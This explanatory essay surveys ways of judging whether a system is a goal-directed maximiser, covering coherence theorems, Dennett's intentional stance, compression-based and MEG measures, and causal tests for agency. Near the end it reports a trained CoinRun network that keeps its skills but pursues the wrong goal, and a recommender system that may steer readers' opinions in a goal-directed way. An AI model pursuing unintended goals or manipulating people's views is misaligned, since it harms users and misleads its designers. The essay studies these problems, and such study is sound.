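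If an agent can move to any of three states at every step, only its last move matters, and an optimal agent can make any moves before then. Earlier choices matter when they rule out later options. If the agent can never leave C, moving there with ten steps left is optimal only if C is at least as good as every other state it could have ended in.

### Near misses and missing information

No real agent chooses perfectly, and Wentworth and Lorell extend the theorem to agents that are only nearly optimal. Suppose the policy always gets within a small amount ε of the best available final value. If the agent always stays put among A, B and C, then no two of their values differ by more than ε. If ε is a dollar, the states can be worth $100, $99.50 and $99, but not $100, $50 and $0.

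Longer chains weaken this conclusion. An agent with one step left might be in any of eleven states in a row, able to move only to a neighbouring state, and always stay put. Each state can be a dollar better than the one before it, so the last can be worth $10 more than the first. The agent never loses more than a dollar by staying, but we can no longer infer from its choices that the first and last states are nearly equal in value.

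The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which state it is in. Wentworth and Lorell say that the proof could easily allow for actions with random effects, but that uncertainty about the current state "completely destroys the proof". The proof assigns a value to being in each state, and an agent that doesn't know its state cannot choose by those values. Such an agent may also have reason to do things that look pointless, such as leaving itself a note. The theorem derives only the agent's values from its behaviour, and a fuller one would also derive its probabilities, as Savage's did.

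The commenter keith_wynroe objected that the theorem assumes most of what a coherence theorem is supposed to prove, because Wentworth and Lorell start with values on final states and ask which policies fit them, rather than deriving a utility function from preferences. This is a fair description of the result, and it means that the theorem gives no reason to expect agents to care about final states. The theorem can still be used to test whether a given agent's behaviour fits such values.

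### Why earlier rewards have to be zero

The result depends on the agent getting no reward before the end. Suppose A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0 as final states, and the agent also earns 3 for every step on which it stays put. Moving can never gain more than 2 in final value and always gives up at least 3, so always staying put is optimal even though the final states have unequal values. We can make any policy optimal in the same way, by rewarding whatever it does at each step by enough to outweigh everything that comes later. This adds Shah's construction to a goal about the final state.

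But the bonus has to be large, because if staying put earned only 1, the agent in C would do better to move to A. So anyone who describes the stay-put agent as a maximiser with unequal final values has to accept that it cares more about staying put than about where it ends up. Wentworth and Lorell conclude more generally that if an incoherent system is a maximiser at all, it must act mostly on short-term goals. In their view, coherence becomes a substantial requirement when an agent acts now to influence something far in the future.

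They compare this to an electric field. For any field, some arrangement of charges would produce it, so a physicist cannot rule out a field just by looking at it. But in a region with no charges, the laws of electricity allow only certain fields. Similarly, the agent can receive rewards at several points in its history, provided there are long stretches without reward between them. If it earns something on day 10 and again on day 20, the theorem's reasoning applies to what it does in between.

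This replaces one choice of domain with another. Instead of listing the resources an agent might care about, we have to say which part of the future we treat as far away and which differences there to count.

### When the final state contains the history

The theorem is informative only if different paths can lead to the same final state. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in a comment on the post that the result becomes trivial if the agent always starts in the same state and its possible paths branch without ever rejoining. Each final state can then be reached by only one path, so whichever path the agent takes is the best way to reach the state it ends in.

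Another exchange below the theorem illustrates this with two prize rooms that an agent can reach from either of two doors. An agent that goes to room A from the front door and room B from the side door is inconsistent, unless the rooms are equally good. Now suppose room A is worth 2, room B is worth 1, and the agent earns a bonus of 3 for walking straight ahead, which leads to A from the front and to B from the side. From the front, A is worth 5 and B is worth 1. From the side, B is worth 4 and A is worth 2. The inconsistency disappears because "room A, reached from the front" and "room A, reached from the side" are now different final states.

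As in Ngo's point about the returning traveller, if the final state records everything the agent did, a utility function over final states is as permissive as one over whole histories. The laws of physics may guarantee such a record. As far as physicists know, the microscopic laws are reversible, so a complete description of the universe in 2050 would determine what happened before. Byrnes notes that a preference never to use one's little finger would then be equivalent to some absurdly complicated preference about the positions and speeds of air molecules on 1 January 2050.

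Byrnes regards this as an irrelevant technicality. Many different routes lead to what is, as far as anyone can measure, the same result. If an agent cares only about what a ledger contains in 2050, it can do whatever it likes for 25 years and then alter the ledger. If nobody could alter the ledger, he would say the agent cares about its history and the ledger is just the means of making it care. Wentworth also points out that the theorem assumes an agent that can see the entire state, which no real agent can do at the level of molecules.

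These replies restore the theorem's content by treating states as the same if they differ only in ways nobody can measure. That restriction seems reasonable, but it does not come from the theorem, and many histories can still be told apart by ordinary records. For example, if a person cares whether she broke a promise, there is often plenty of measurable evidence of whether she did.

### Can a suitable encoding make anything an optimiser?

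keith_wynroe turned this into a more general objection. Take any system, find out what its effects on some distant region will be, and then choose a way of describing that region in which those effects have the shortest descriptions. By that standard the system is optimising something far away. A rock drifting through space would qualify. He concludes that nothing is an optimiser in itself, only relative to an encoding or to a set of properties that somebody finds interesting.

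Another commenter replied that physical systems can implement only some encodings. The argument uses the standard fact that a universal computer can run any program if it first receives a suitable translator. If a description takes n bits on computer 2, and a translator from computer 2 to computer 1 takes p bits, then computer 1 needs at most n + p bits. Suppose the drifting rock's effects take a million bits to describe in an ordinary encoding and 100 bits in a specially made one. The translator for the special encoding must then take at least 999,900 bits, so the special encoding itself contains most of the complexity.

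The commenter also argued that a moral rule recast as a goal about the history of the universe would probably need a description of around 2 to the power of 10⁸⁰ bits. Any encoding that made this description short would itself be too complex for a physical system to implement, so the same goals would count as natural under all the remaining encodings.

Counting the length of a goal's description is sound, but the estimated length is doubtful. Armstrong and Mindermann found that a reward for doing whatever a policy does is barely more complex than the policy, so a simple policy gives a fairly simple goal about histories. If the laws of physics are reversible, even a goal about the final state can have a short description, such as "run the laws backwards from this state and check whether the finger ever moved." Nobody could measure the state or do the calculation, but description length does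 not account for limits on measurement and computing power.

keith_wynroe also replied that a short translator still leaves room for large disagreements. If we give each hypothesis a weight that halves with every extra bit, a translator of 100 bits allows two encodings to differ about a hypothesis by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, found a related problem with AIXI, an idealised agent whose beliefs favour environments that are simple to describe. Changing the universal computer changes the length of a description only by a constant, but an unlucky or malicious choice of computer can make AIXI behave drastically badly.

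When the task is prediction, a familiar reply is that predictors that start from different universal computers converge as they see more data (Neth 2022, *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*). Convergence does not help an observer who chooses an encoding to fit an agent's behaviour, because he can choose another one when the agent does something new.

So the objection succeeds against anyone who calls a system an optimiser without saying what it optimises, but it does not refute a claim that names the distant outcome in advance. If an engineer predicts that a machine will keep a reservoir full next summer and the machine empties it, the prediction was wrong, even if the empty reservoir has a short description in some other encoding. keith_wynroe accepts that fixing the encoding first limits what can count as a goal. He complains that people prove something about maximisers in general and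 then assume, without argument, that powerful machines will maximise the sort of thing humans would name.

### Letting reward depend only on the environment

Vanessa Kosoy offers a more principled way to decide which differences count. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) studies agents that learn to maximise a reward they cannot always see. For example, someone who donates to a malaria charity may never find out whether the donation saved anyone, but somebody could investigate.

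Kosoy identifies the state of the environment with how it would respond to anything the agent might do from now on. For each possible action, an "instrumental state" gives the probability of each observation and the instrumental state that would follow it. If no course of action could reveal a difference between two situations, they are the same instrumental state. An instrumental reward function assigns a number to each state and must be continuous. The reward for a mixture of two states must also be the corresponding average of their rewards, because no experiment could distinguish the mixture from a lottery between the two states.

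She proves that this is equivalent to a definition in terms of experiments, in which every instrumental reward function has an experiment that is certain to end and whose average score equals the reward of the state it started in. Her example is a machine, Clippy, that wants paperclips inside a closed box. It can shape scrap metal in the box by pulling levers, and it can open a shutter to look, but opening the shutter ruins the metal. Clippy can test its methods by looking now and then, but it has to leave the shutter closed most of the time for the paperclips to exist. The reward depends on what is in the box, even when Clippy cannot see it.

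Kosoy notes that if the reward may also depend on the agent's past actions and observations, every policy is optimal for some reward, much as in Shah's construction. She suggests that a reward that depends only on the environment models goal-directed behaviour better. She writes that being optimal for such a reward "seems like a stronger condition", but does not prove how much behaviour it excludes.

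Her restriction deals with Ngo's difficulty about memory. An agent's policy can depend on what it remembers, so it can travel to gather information and use what it learned, but its reward cannot depend on the memory. If the traveller returns to a San Francisco that would respond to her exactly as before, she is in the same state, even if she remembers Berkeley. Her bank balance and her sunburn are still part of the state, because she could check them.

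The restriction is weaker when the agent's behaviour leaves traces. An instrumental reward cannot favour the robot's twitching for its own sake if nothing records its movements, but if a camera films the robot, the film is part of the environment, and a reward can depend on how many twitches it shows.

Kosoy's restriction also excludes some goals that people have. Suppose an author wants somebody to be reading her book in every year for a thousand years, and would count a single year without a reader as complete failure. If she received a reward of 1 for each year with a reader, one missed year would reduce the total by only a thousandth. Kosoy herself raises the case of a bodyguard robot that can save its client from assassins only by a manoeuvre that destroys the robot. Protecting the client is a goal about the outside world, but instrumental states consist of what the agent could go on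 to observe, so Kosoy's definition does not seem to support a strategy that ends with the agent's destruction.

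## Testing the description by how well it compresses and predicts behaviour

We can also judge a utility function by how much easier it makes describing and predicting an agent's behaviour. The one in Shah's recipe doesn't help, because we have to copy out the agent's entire policy to write it down. But if a short statement of what an agent wants lets us predict hundreds of its choices, calling the agent a maximiser is informative.

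### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that something has beliefs and desires exactly when we can successfully predict its behaviour by assuming it has them. In *True Believers* (1981), he describes three ways to predict what an object will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the object's construction. From the design stance, we assume it will work as its maker intended, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly.

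In one of Dennett's examples, Mrs Gardner answers the telephone and repeats aloud that the caller will be home within the hour and is bringing the boss to dinner. She asks the caller to bring a bottle of wine. Anyone listening can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian with a perfect knowledge of physics could predict this too, but only by calculating the car's path through every junction. In another example, a stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different finger movements and sounds, all with the same effect on the market. Dennett thinks the Martian would miss what these have in common, because we only see it if we describe them as ways of placing an order.

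Dennett's intentional stance helps us predict a chess player's moves. Most positions allow many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering, so assuming that the player wants to win eliminates most of the possibilities before she moves. We could also say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett rules the lectern out because we already knew it would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but Dennett insists that how well it then works is an objective fact.

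He later connected this idea to compression in *Real Patterns* (1991). As Geometry Matters summarises his criterion, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is more efficient than copying out every bit, whether or not anyone can find that description. The site illustrates this with six images of a chequerboard, each 65 KB before compression. The clean image compresses to 1 KB. As the noise increases, the compressed sizes rise to 19, 30, 46 and 58 KB, and the noisiest image still takes 65 KB.

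Something can be precisely defined without being useful. Dennett defines his "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses all the socks he has ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but nobody needs it to predict anything. Similarly, the twitching robot's utility function is well defined, but nobody needs it to predict what the robot will do.

### What a utility function saves

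Suppose an agent chooses between N outcomes, two at a time. A complete list of its choices has N(N − 1)/2 entries, which is 45 for ten outcomes and 4,950 for a hundred. If the choices are transitive, we can replace the list with N utilities, one for each outcome.

With ten outcomes and no ties, recording an agent's choice from every pair takes 45 bits, one for each choice. There are about 3.6 million ways to rank ten outcomes, so a ranking can be recorded in 22 bits. A ranking can replace the list of choices only if the list is transitive. Only about one in 9.7 million possible lists is, so finding that a ranking fits an agent's choices is informative.

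A ranking is all we need for choices between outcomes that are certain, but the N utilities also determine every choice between lotteries, and there are infinitely many lotteries over even two outcomes. For example, the householder's utilities for 36, 64 and 100 are 6, 8 and 10. From these we can work out that she prefers 64 for certain to a lottery with a 40% chance of 100 and a 60% chance of 36, and we can do the same for any other mixture.

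Most of this compression is lost if the outcomes are whole histories. The utility of a sum of money can be reused whenever that sum appears in another choice. Histories do not recur, so if each one has a separate utility, that utility may help with only one prediction.

A model that predicts behaviour well also lets us compress the record of it. If the model gives probability p to an agent's action, we can record that action in about log₂(1/p) bits. An action with a probability of one half takes one bit, and an action with a probability of 0.9 takes about 0.15. We also have to count the bits needed to state the model.

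### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg turn Dennett's idea into a calculation that compares two ways of describing a system. We can describe it as a device that follows a rule for converting inputs into outputs, or as an agent with a goal, in which case we work out which actions would achieve that goal.

They begin with three of Dennett's examples. Physics describes a falling stone more simply than a goal does, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves its parabolic path unexplained. For a thermostat, the device description "heat when the room is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer, for which they use the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program. The network plays well even without searching ahead. Describing it as a device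 takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but describing its goal of winning at go takes only a few words.

The calculation starts with an even chance that the system is an agent. Let G be the probability of the observed actions, averaged over the possible goals, and let D be their probability averaged over the possible devices. By Bayes' rule,

P(agent, given the behaviour) = G / (G + D).

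Orseau and colleagues apply this to a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. Described as an agent, the triangle has one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon. Described as a device, it responds only to its last move and to what is in the cell in front of it. These inputs have 24 combinations, and the triangle can respond to each with one of four moves, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, fixed rules. Both descriptions allow for mistakes, and the calculation averages over every possible error rate.

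Suppose the triangle crosses eight empty cells in a straight line and reaches the red balloon on its ninth move. If each move was the single best one for reaching the balloon, we can work out from their formulas that G is about 1/40. The device formula gives D = 1/660, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is about 94%.

Suppose the triangle makes one lap of a square room in 40 moves, keeping to the walls, with the balloons away from its path. It finishes where it started, so 20 of its moves took it further from any given balloon. Describing the triangle as a device that goes straight until it meets a wall and then turns explains this path far better, and D is more than a million times as large as G.

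Orseau and colleagues report that in their experiments, too, some behaviours are better described as those of agents and others as those of devices. They let the triangle change its goal with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, and find that it still counts as an agent if it does so rarely.

The answer depends heavily on which goals we include. If the straight-line example had 100 equally likely goals, and only the red balloon fitted the triangle's movement, G would fall to 1/1,000 and the probability that the triangle is an agent would fall from 94% to about 40%, even though it had moved in the same way.

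The result also depends on how we weight the devices. One option is to include every computable rule and halve its weight for each extra bit in its program. Some of these programs contain a planner and a goal, so the set of devices already includes agents. If the planner takes 1,000 bits, describing something as an agent saves at most about 1,000 bits.

Orseau and colleagues suggest a different weighting that also penalises devices for the time they take to run. A device that includes a planner is then heavily penalised, but the agent description is not penalised for the time its planning takes, so everything may start to look like an agent. They therefore suggest giving a goal of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ), which makes the weight of a 20-bit goal about a million times smaller. We cannot determine which weighting is right from the system's behaviour. Their paper's subtitle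 calls this a "relative" definition of agency because the answer depends on the observer's assumptions.

### Measuring a noisy maximiser against chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes another measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it is trying to maximise a given utility function than by assuming that it acts at random.

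Their main example is a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right, with equal probability, and then goes left or right. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. To allow for mistakes, they model the mouse as a noisy maximiser, which chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's expected utility. If β is 0, the mouse moves at random. As β increases, it gets closer to always choosing the cheese, and if β is negative, it tends to avoid it. This is the most random way of achieving any given level of expected utility, so the model assumes as little else as possible about the mouse.

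Write π for the agent's actual policy and π_β for the noisy maximiser. If the agent has n actions available at each step, then

MEG(π) = the maximum over β of E_π[ Σ ( ln π_β(action | situation) − ln(1/n) ) ].

The sum runs over the agent's decisions, and E_π is the average over what happens when the agent follows its actual policy. The units are nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

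Suppose the mouse chooses the cheese 90% of the time. With the best β, the model also chooses the cheese 90% of the time, and the average log probability it gives the mouse's choices is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.325. A model that chooses at random gets ln 0.5 = −0.693. The difference is about 0.37 nats per choice.

| How often the mouse chooses the cheese | Best β | Average log probability | MEG, in nats |
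|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Infinite | 0 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 1.10 | −0.33 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.69 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 10% | −1.10 | −0.33 | 0.37 |

A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time scores as highly as one that chooses it 90% of the time, because both are equally far from chance. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score could be made negative when an agent does worse than chance.

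A list of the mouse's 100 directions takes 100 bits. If we know where the cheese was each time and that the mouse goes towards it 90% of the time, we need only about 47 bits, which saves 53. The whole description is shorter only if stating the mouse's goal and error rate takes fewer than 53 bits. MEG does not subtract the bits needed to state them.

Under this measure, total indifference always scores 0, because the noisy maximiser then acts at random whatever β is. An agent also scores 0 for any goal that its actions cannot affect.

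### Finding the best-fitting utility function

When decisions affect one another, the algorithm has to account for later decisions. If we know the utility function, the algorithm starts with a guess for β and works backwards from the last step. For each action, it calculates the expected utility of taking that action and then continuing as a noisy maximiser, with an adjustment for randomness. It converts these values into probabilities and compares the model's total expected utility with the agent's. It raises β if the agent's is higher and lowers β if the agent's is lower. The model's fit has only one peak as β varies, so repeating these steps leads to the best β.

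If we don't know the utility function, the algorithm uses a neural network in its place and adjusts the network's parameters along with β. This search can stop at a utility function that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so the result is a lower bound on the true score.

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff between them. Wind pushes it an extra square upwards with probability 0.3. The agent gets a reward of 10 on the goal, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else. In one experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to four and used the optimal policy for each size. In the other, they made the agent act randomly more and more often.

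| Policy | MEG for the actual reward | MEG with an unknown utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% random | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% random | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% random | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% random | 0.008 | 0.091 |

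A larger goal is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. This explains most of the fall in the middle column, although the score rises slightly for the largest goal. The last column stays high because the optimal policy always leads to the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the agent's actions well, even though the agent was also rewarded for reaching others.

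For the one-square goal, the search found a utility function that scored 34.3, but the actual reward scored 37.8. If the network could represent the actual reward, the search missed a higher-scoring function.

The drop from 37.8 to 2.4 when only 10% of actions are random is surprisingly large. The likely reason is that a noisy maximiser makes serious mistakes much less often than minor ones, but this agent was as likely to walk off the cliff as to make any other mistake. To allow for that, β has to be low, and the model then predicts the agent's sensible moves badly. Orseau and colleagues' model treats all wrong moves as equally likely, so it should fit this agent better. Both measures therefore depend on which mistakes we expect a maximiser to make.

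### Which outcomes to measure

Anyone using MEG still has to choose an outcome domain. If the utility function may depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy, including constant twitching, gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the actions out, as they did in CliffWorld, where utility depended only on the agent's position. They mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. But if we leave out what an agent cares about because we did not think to measure it, the agent may get a low score.

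They also prove that if an agent's choices can affect next week only through their effects on tomorrow, and we allow any utility function over each, the agent's score for tomorrow is at least as high as its score for next week. We can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for the outcome, but we can't tell from a high score for tomorrow whether the agent cares about tomorrow for its own sake.

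The score also depends on which situations the agent encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move may lead to different parts of the environment and so get very different scores. We cannot calculate MEG from recordings of the agent's behaviour alone, because we must be able to try other policies in the same environment.

### Why a thermostat scores so well

Suppose a room is too cold half the time and too warm the other half, and a thermostat always switches the heating on or off correctly. If the thermostat's utility is 1 for a correct setting and −1 for a wrong one, the calculation is the same as for a mouse that always finds the cheese. The thermostat scores 0.69 nats per decision, the maximum.

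This happens because MEG compares the maximiser only with random behaviour. The rule "heat when the room is too cold" predicts the thermostat's behaviour as accurately as any goal does. A high score is therefore no evidence that a goal describes the system better than a short list of responses would. *Agents and Devices* makes that comparison and finds that the thermostat is a borderline case.

Dennett accepts that we can take the intentional stance towards a thermostat, but he thinks it is a very poor example of a believer. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about it is specific to temperature. He imagines adding an eye that recognises shivering people, enough geography to know that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes it harder to use the machine for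 anything except heating a room. A list of its responses would also become much longer, while a description of its goal would stay about the same length.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett's "unity condition", in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, gives a reason to treat animals and simple thermostats differently. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many stimuli, and no single chemical explanation covers all of these actions and nothing else. The actions belong together because the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. One mechanism explains everything a simple thermostat does, so its behaviour is already unified without mentioning a goal.

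We can also compare the policies that random goals produce with policies chosen at random. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) divide the probability of getting a policy from a random goal by the probability of choosing that policy at random. In the earlier example, an agent can move once between states A, B and C, and we now choose the three final values at random, with no ties. "Always go to A" is optimal a third of the time and is one of 27 possible policies, so its ratio is 1/3 divided by 1/27, or 9. "Always stay put" is never optimal, so its ratio is 0.

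To estimate such ratios in larger cases, Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions. They found optimal policies for half of them and used random policies for the rest, then trained a classifier to tell the two apart. The most useful feature was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Policies the classifier rated as more goal-directed did so less often and tended to keep more states within reach. This is reasonable when goals are random, but a watchman whose only goal was to stay at his gate would probably get a low rating.

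### When several interpretations fit

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2025), McGregor, timorl and Virgo study which beliefs and goals we can attribute to a system if we know how it would respond to any sequence of inputs. They represent the beliefs and goal as an imaginary environment that sometimes produces a success signal, which the system may be unable to see. The description fits if the system's behaviour maximises the probability of at least one success in that environment.

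Every system has a description of this kind, though it may be trivial. For instance, if success is certain whatever the system does, all behaviour is optimal. McGregor and colleagues therefore also ask when a description makes only one behaviour optimal. They prove that such a description exists for every deterministic system and no others.

Utility maximisation alone doesn't explain why the mouse chooses the cheese 90% of the time. If the cheese were better, the mouse should always choose it. If both directions were equally good, choosing the cheese 90% of the time would be optimal, but so would 50% or 10%. No utility function makes 90% the only right answer, which is why MEG needs a model of mistakes. The exception is when memory is limited, because an agent that cannot remember where it has been may do best by acting at random.

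The same paper shows how the attributed beliefs can change over time. A description that fits now will still fit after the next observation if we update the system's beliefs by Bayes' rule and also assume that it has not yet succeeded. We make this assumption, even though the system may have succeeded without knowing it, because the goal is to succeed at least once and its later actions matter only if it has failed so far. Someone who posts another copy of a letter in case the earlier ones were lost can reason the same way.

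Updating beliefs like this gives one acceptable interpretation, but there are usually others. A mouse that runs left may want the cheese and believe it is on the left, or want to avoid the cheese and believe it is on the right. More generally, the same behaviour can fit many combinations of a goal and a model of the world (Levine 2026, *Math for AI Safety*).

Some interpretations of the same behaviour may not treat the agent as maximising expected utility. Levine compares the standard account with active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which a goal is a probability distribution over what the agent would like to observe. An animal that gives nearly all the probability to a body temperature of 37°C finds it surprising to be cold, and acts to warm itself up. If we take the logarithm of each probability as a utility, avoiding surprise is the same as maximising expected utility. But active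 inference also gives the agent a direct reason to seek information. An animal that looks behind a rock may expect the information to be useful later, as in the standard account, or may value finding out for its own sake, as in active inference.

Dennett accepts that two interpretations of a person may predict her behaviour equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct. He thinks each can describe a real pattern. He expects such ties to be rare for people, because we have so many ways of learning about the world and acting on it. Two interpretations of a simpler system may make the same predictions until we change what its actions lead to.

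## Testing whether behaviour changes when its consequences change

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as a valve would. In a wider pipe the rock would stay the same size and water would run past it, even though everything it does in the first pipe fits the description that it wants the pipe blocked. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

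*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses these examples to introduce its definition of an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. The scores in the previous section measure how well a goal predicts what a system does, whereas this definition concerns what the system would do if those effects changed. The definition excludes the twitching robot, which would twitch whatever the effects. It also works for a system that makes a single choice between two actions, where a goal cannot compress the behaviour because its description is already very short.

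### Finding the agent in a diagram

In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The mouse chooses a direction, but the floor is icy. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slides the opposite way otherwise. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The ordinary causal diagram has three variables:

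choice → position → cheese obtained

Kenton and colleagues pair each variable with a mechanism variable, which represents how that part of the system works. The mechanism of the choice is the mouse's decision rule, the mechanism of the position is the chance of slipping, and the mechanism of the last variable is where the cheese tends to be. Changing a mechanism means making a lasting change that the mouse can find out about. Picking the mouse up once and putting it down on the left changes its position but no mechanism.

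If the mouse aims to the right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. We can work out how a mouse that wants cheese should respond to each change.

| Chance of landing where it aims | Chance the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese, aiming right | Chance of cheese, aiming left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
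| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |

An experimenter can find out which part of the system is the agent by intervening. She picks two variables, holds all the others fixed, changes the first and watches the second. If the second responds, she draws an arrow from the first to the second. Here the mouse's decision rule changes when she moves the cheese and when she alters the ice, so she draws an arrow to the rule from each of those mechanisms.

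She then needs to separate what the mouse cares about from what it uses to get it. She breaks the link between position and cheese, for example by giving the mouse cheese nine times in ten wherever it ends up. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. She also breaks the link between choice and position, so that the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up. If the mouse still changed its rule when she moved the cheese, the consequences of its choice would not be the reason.

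An arrow is terminal if it remains after the first kind of cut but disappears after the second. In this diagram, the only terminal arrow runs from the cheese mechanism to the decision rule. The procedure labels the choice as a decision because the arrow ends at its rule, and the cheese as a utility because the arrow starts at its mechanism.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram, assuming that every agent knows about each change and maximises expected utility after it. So the proof doesn't show that a system that adapts must be a maximiser. A mouse that followed the cheese but ignored the ice, for example, would respond to an outcome without maximising its expected utility.

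The labels also depend on which variables the experimenter records. If she records the mouse's position but not the cheese, the procedure labels the position as the utility. If a person and a robot share the same utility, the procedure treats them as one agent.

The diagram can still reveal influence that is easy to miss. Some researchers had proposed rewarding a recommender system for predicted clicks from a model of the reader, instead of actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change readers' opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that such a model is usually trained on past clicks. If readers' opinions began to respond differently to recommended articles, the model would change, and so would the recommendations. By their test, the system may therefore be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

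### Three sources of adaptation

Behaviour can become adapted to its consequences in at least three ways. An agent can work out the consequences when it chooses, or learn by trial and error which actions work best. Selection can also adapt behaviour over generations, if individuals whose inherited behaviour happens to work well leave more offspring.

Imagine three mice that have always gone right. One works out where the cheese is likely to be, one has learned from experience to go right, and one inherited the tendency from ancestors that ate well by doing so. Now we move most of the cheese to the left.

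| What we allow after moving the cheese | Mouse that works it out | Mouse that learns by trial | Mouse with an inherited turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| We show the mouse the change and let it choose once | Goes left | Goes right | Goes right |
| We give the same mouse many trials | Goes left | Goes left | Goes right |
| We breed many generations | Descendants go left | Descendants go left | Descendants go left, if the turn varies between mice |

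Whether the mouse with the inherited turn acts for the sake of cheese depends on whether we test the mouse or its lineage. Kenton and colleagues find the same with a thermostat. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. By their definition, the thermostat alone is therefore not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which builds on their definition, scores the thermostat alone and finds no adaptation, because its temperature thresholds are fixed.

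"Discovering Agents" makes the same distinction in reinforcement learning, where an algorithm adjusts a program's policy to earn more reward. It counts the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy, because most such programs stop learning after training.

Which of these verdicts to use depends on what we want to predict. If we want to predict how warm the cold room will be tonight, we need to know about the thermostat on the wall, but the manufacturer's response matters more for predicting how warm houses will be in ten years.

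### Why identical behaviour can come apart

The three mice behaved identically until we moved the cheese, so we could not have predicted from their earlier choices which would go left. The process inside each mouse matters because it determines what the mouse will do after a change that has not happened yet.

Even if we know that a system works out consequences, its past choices may not tell us what it believes about them. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical program that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works on its current patients. Their equations imply that treatment A succeeds 60% of the time and treatment B 40%, so the program chooses A. It is then used for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level.

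Two models of the disease agree on everything anyone has observed so far but differ about the second drug. With that drug, A succeeds 80% of the time and B 20% under the first model, while A succeeds 40% of the time and B 80% under the second. A program that learned the first model would keep choosing A, and one that learned the second would switch to B. Both programs have the same record, and each maximises the patient's chance of success under the model it learned.

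Bellot and colleagues also derive an exact condition under which an observer can rule out a choice in advance. Roughly, ruling out a choice is easier if the new situation was already common among the old ones. In the medical example, the observer can rule out neither treatment.

### CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows that a trained program's behaviour can depart from its apparent goal in this way. The researchers trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and nothing else scored. They trained the network for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end.

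They then put the coin in random places. The network still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They call it goal misgeneralisation when a program keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for something other than what it was trained to achieve.

A network that ignores the coin will still run into it often. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a network trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, included to show how often an agent gets the coin in passing, got it in 55.50%. The small difference could arise because the trained network was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

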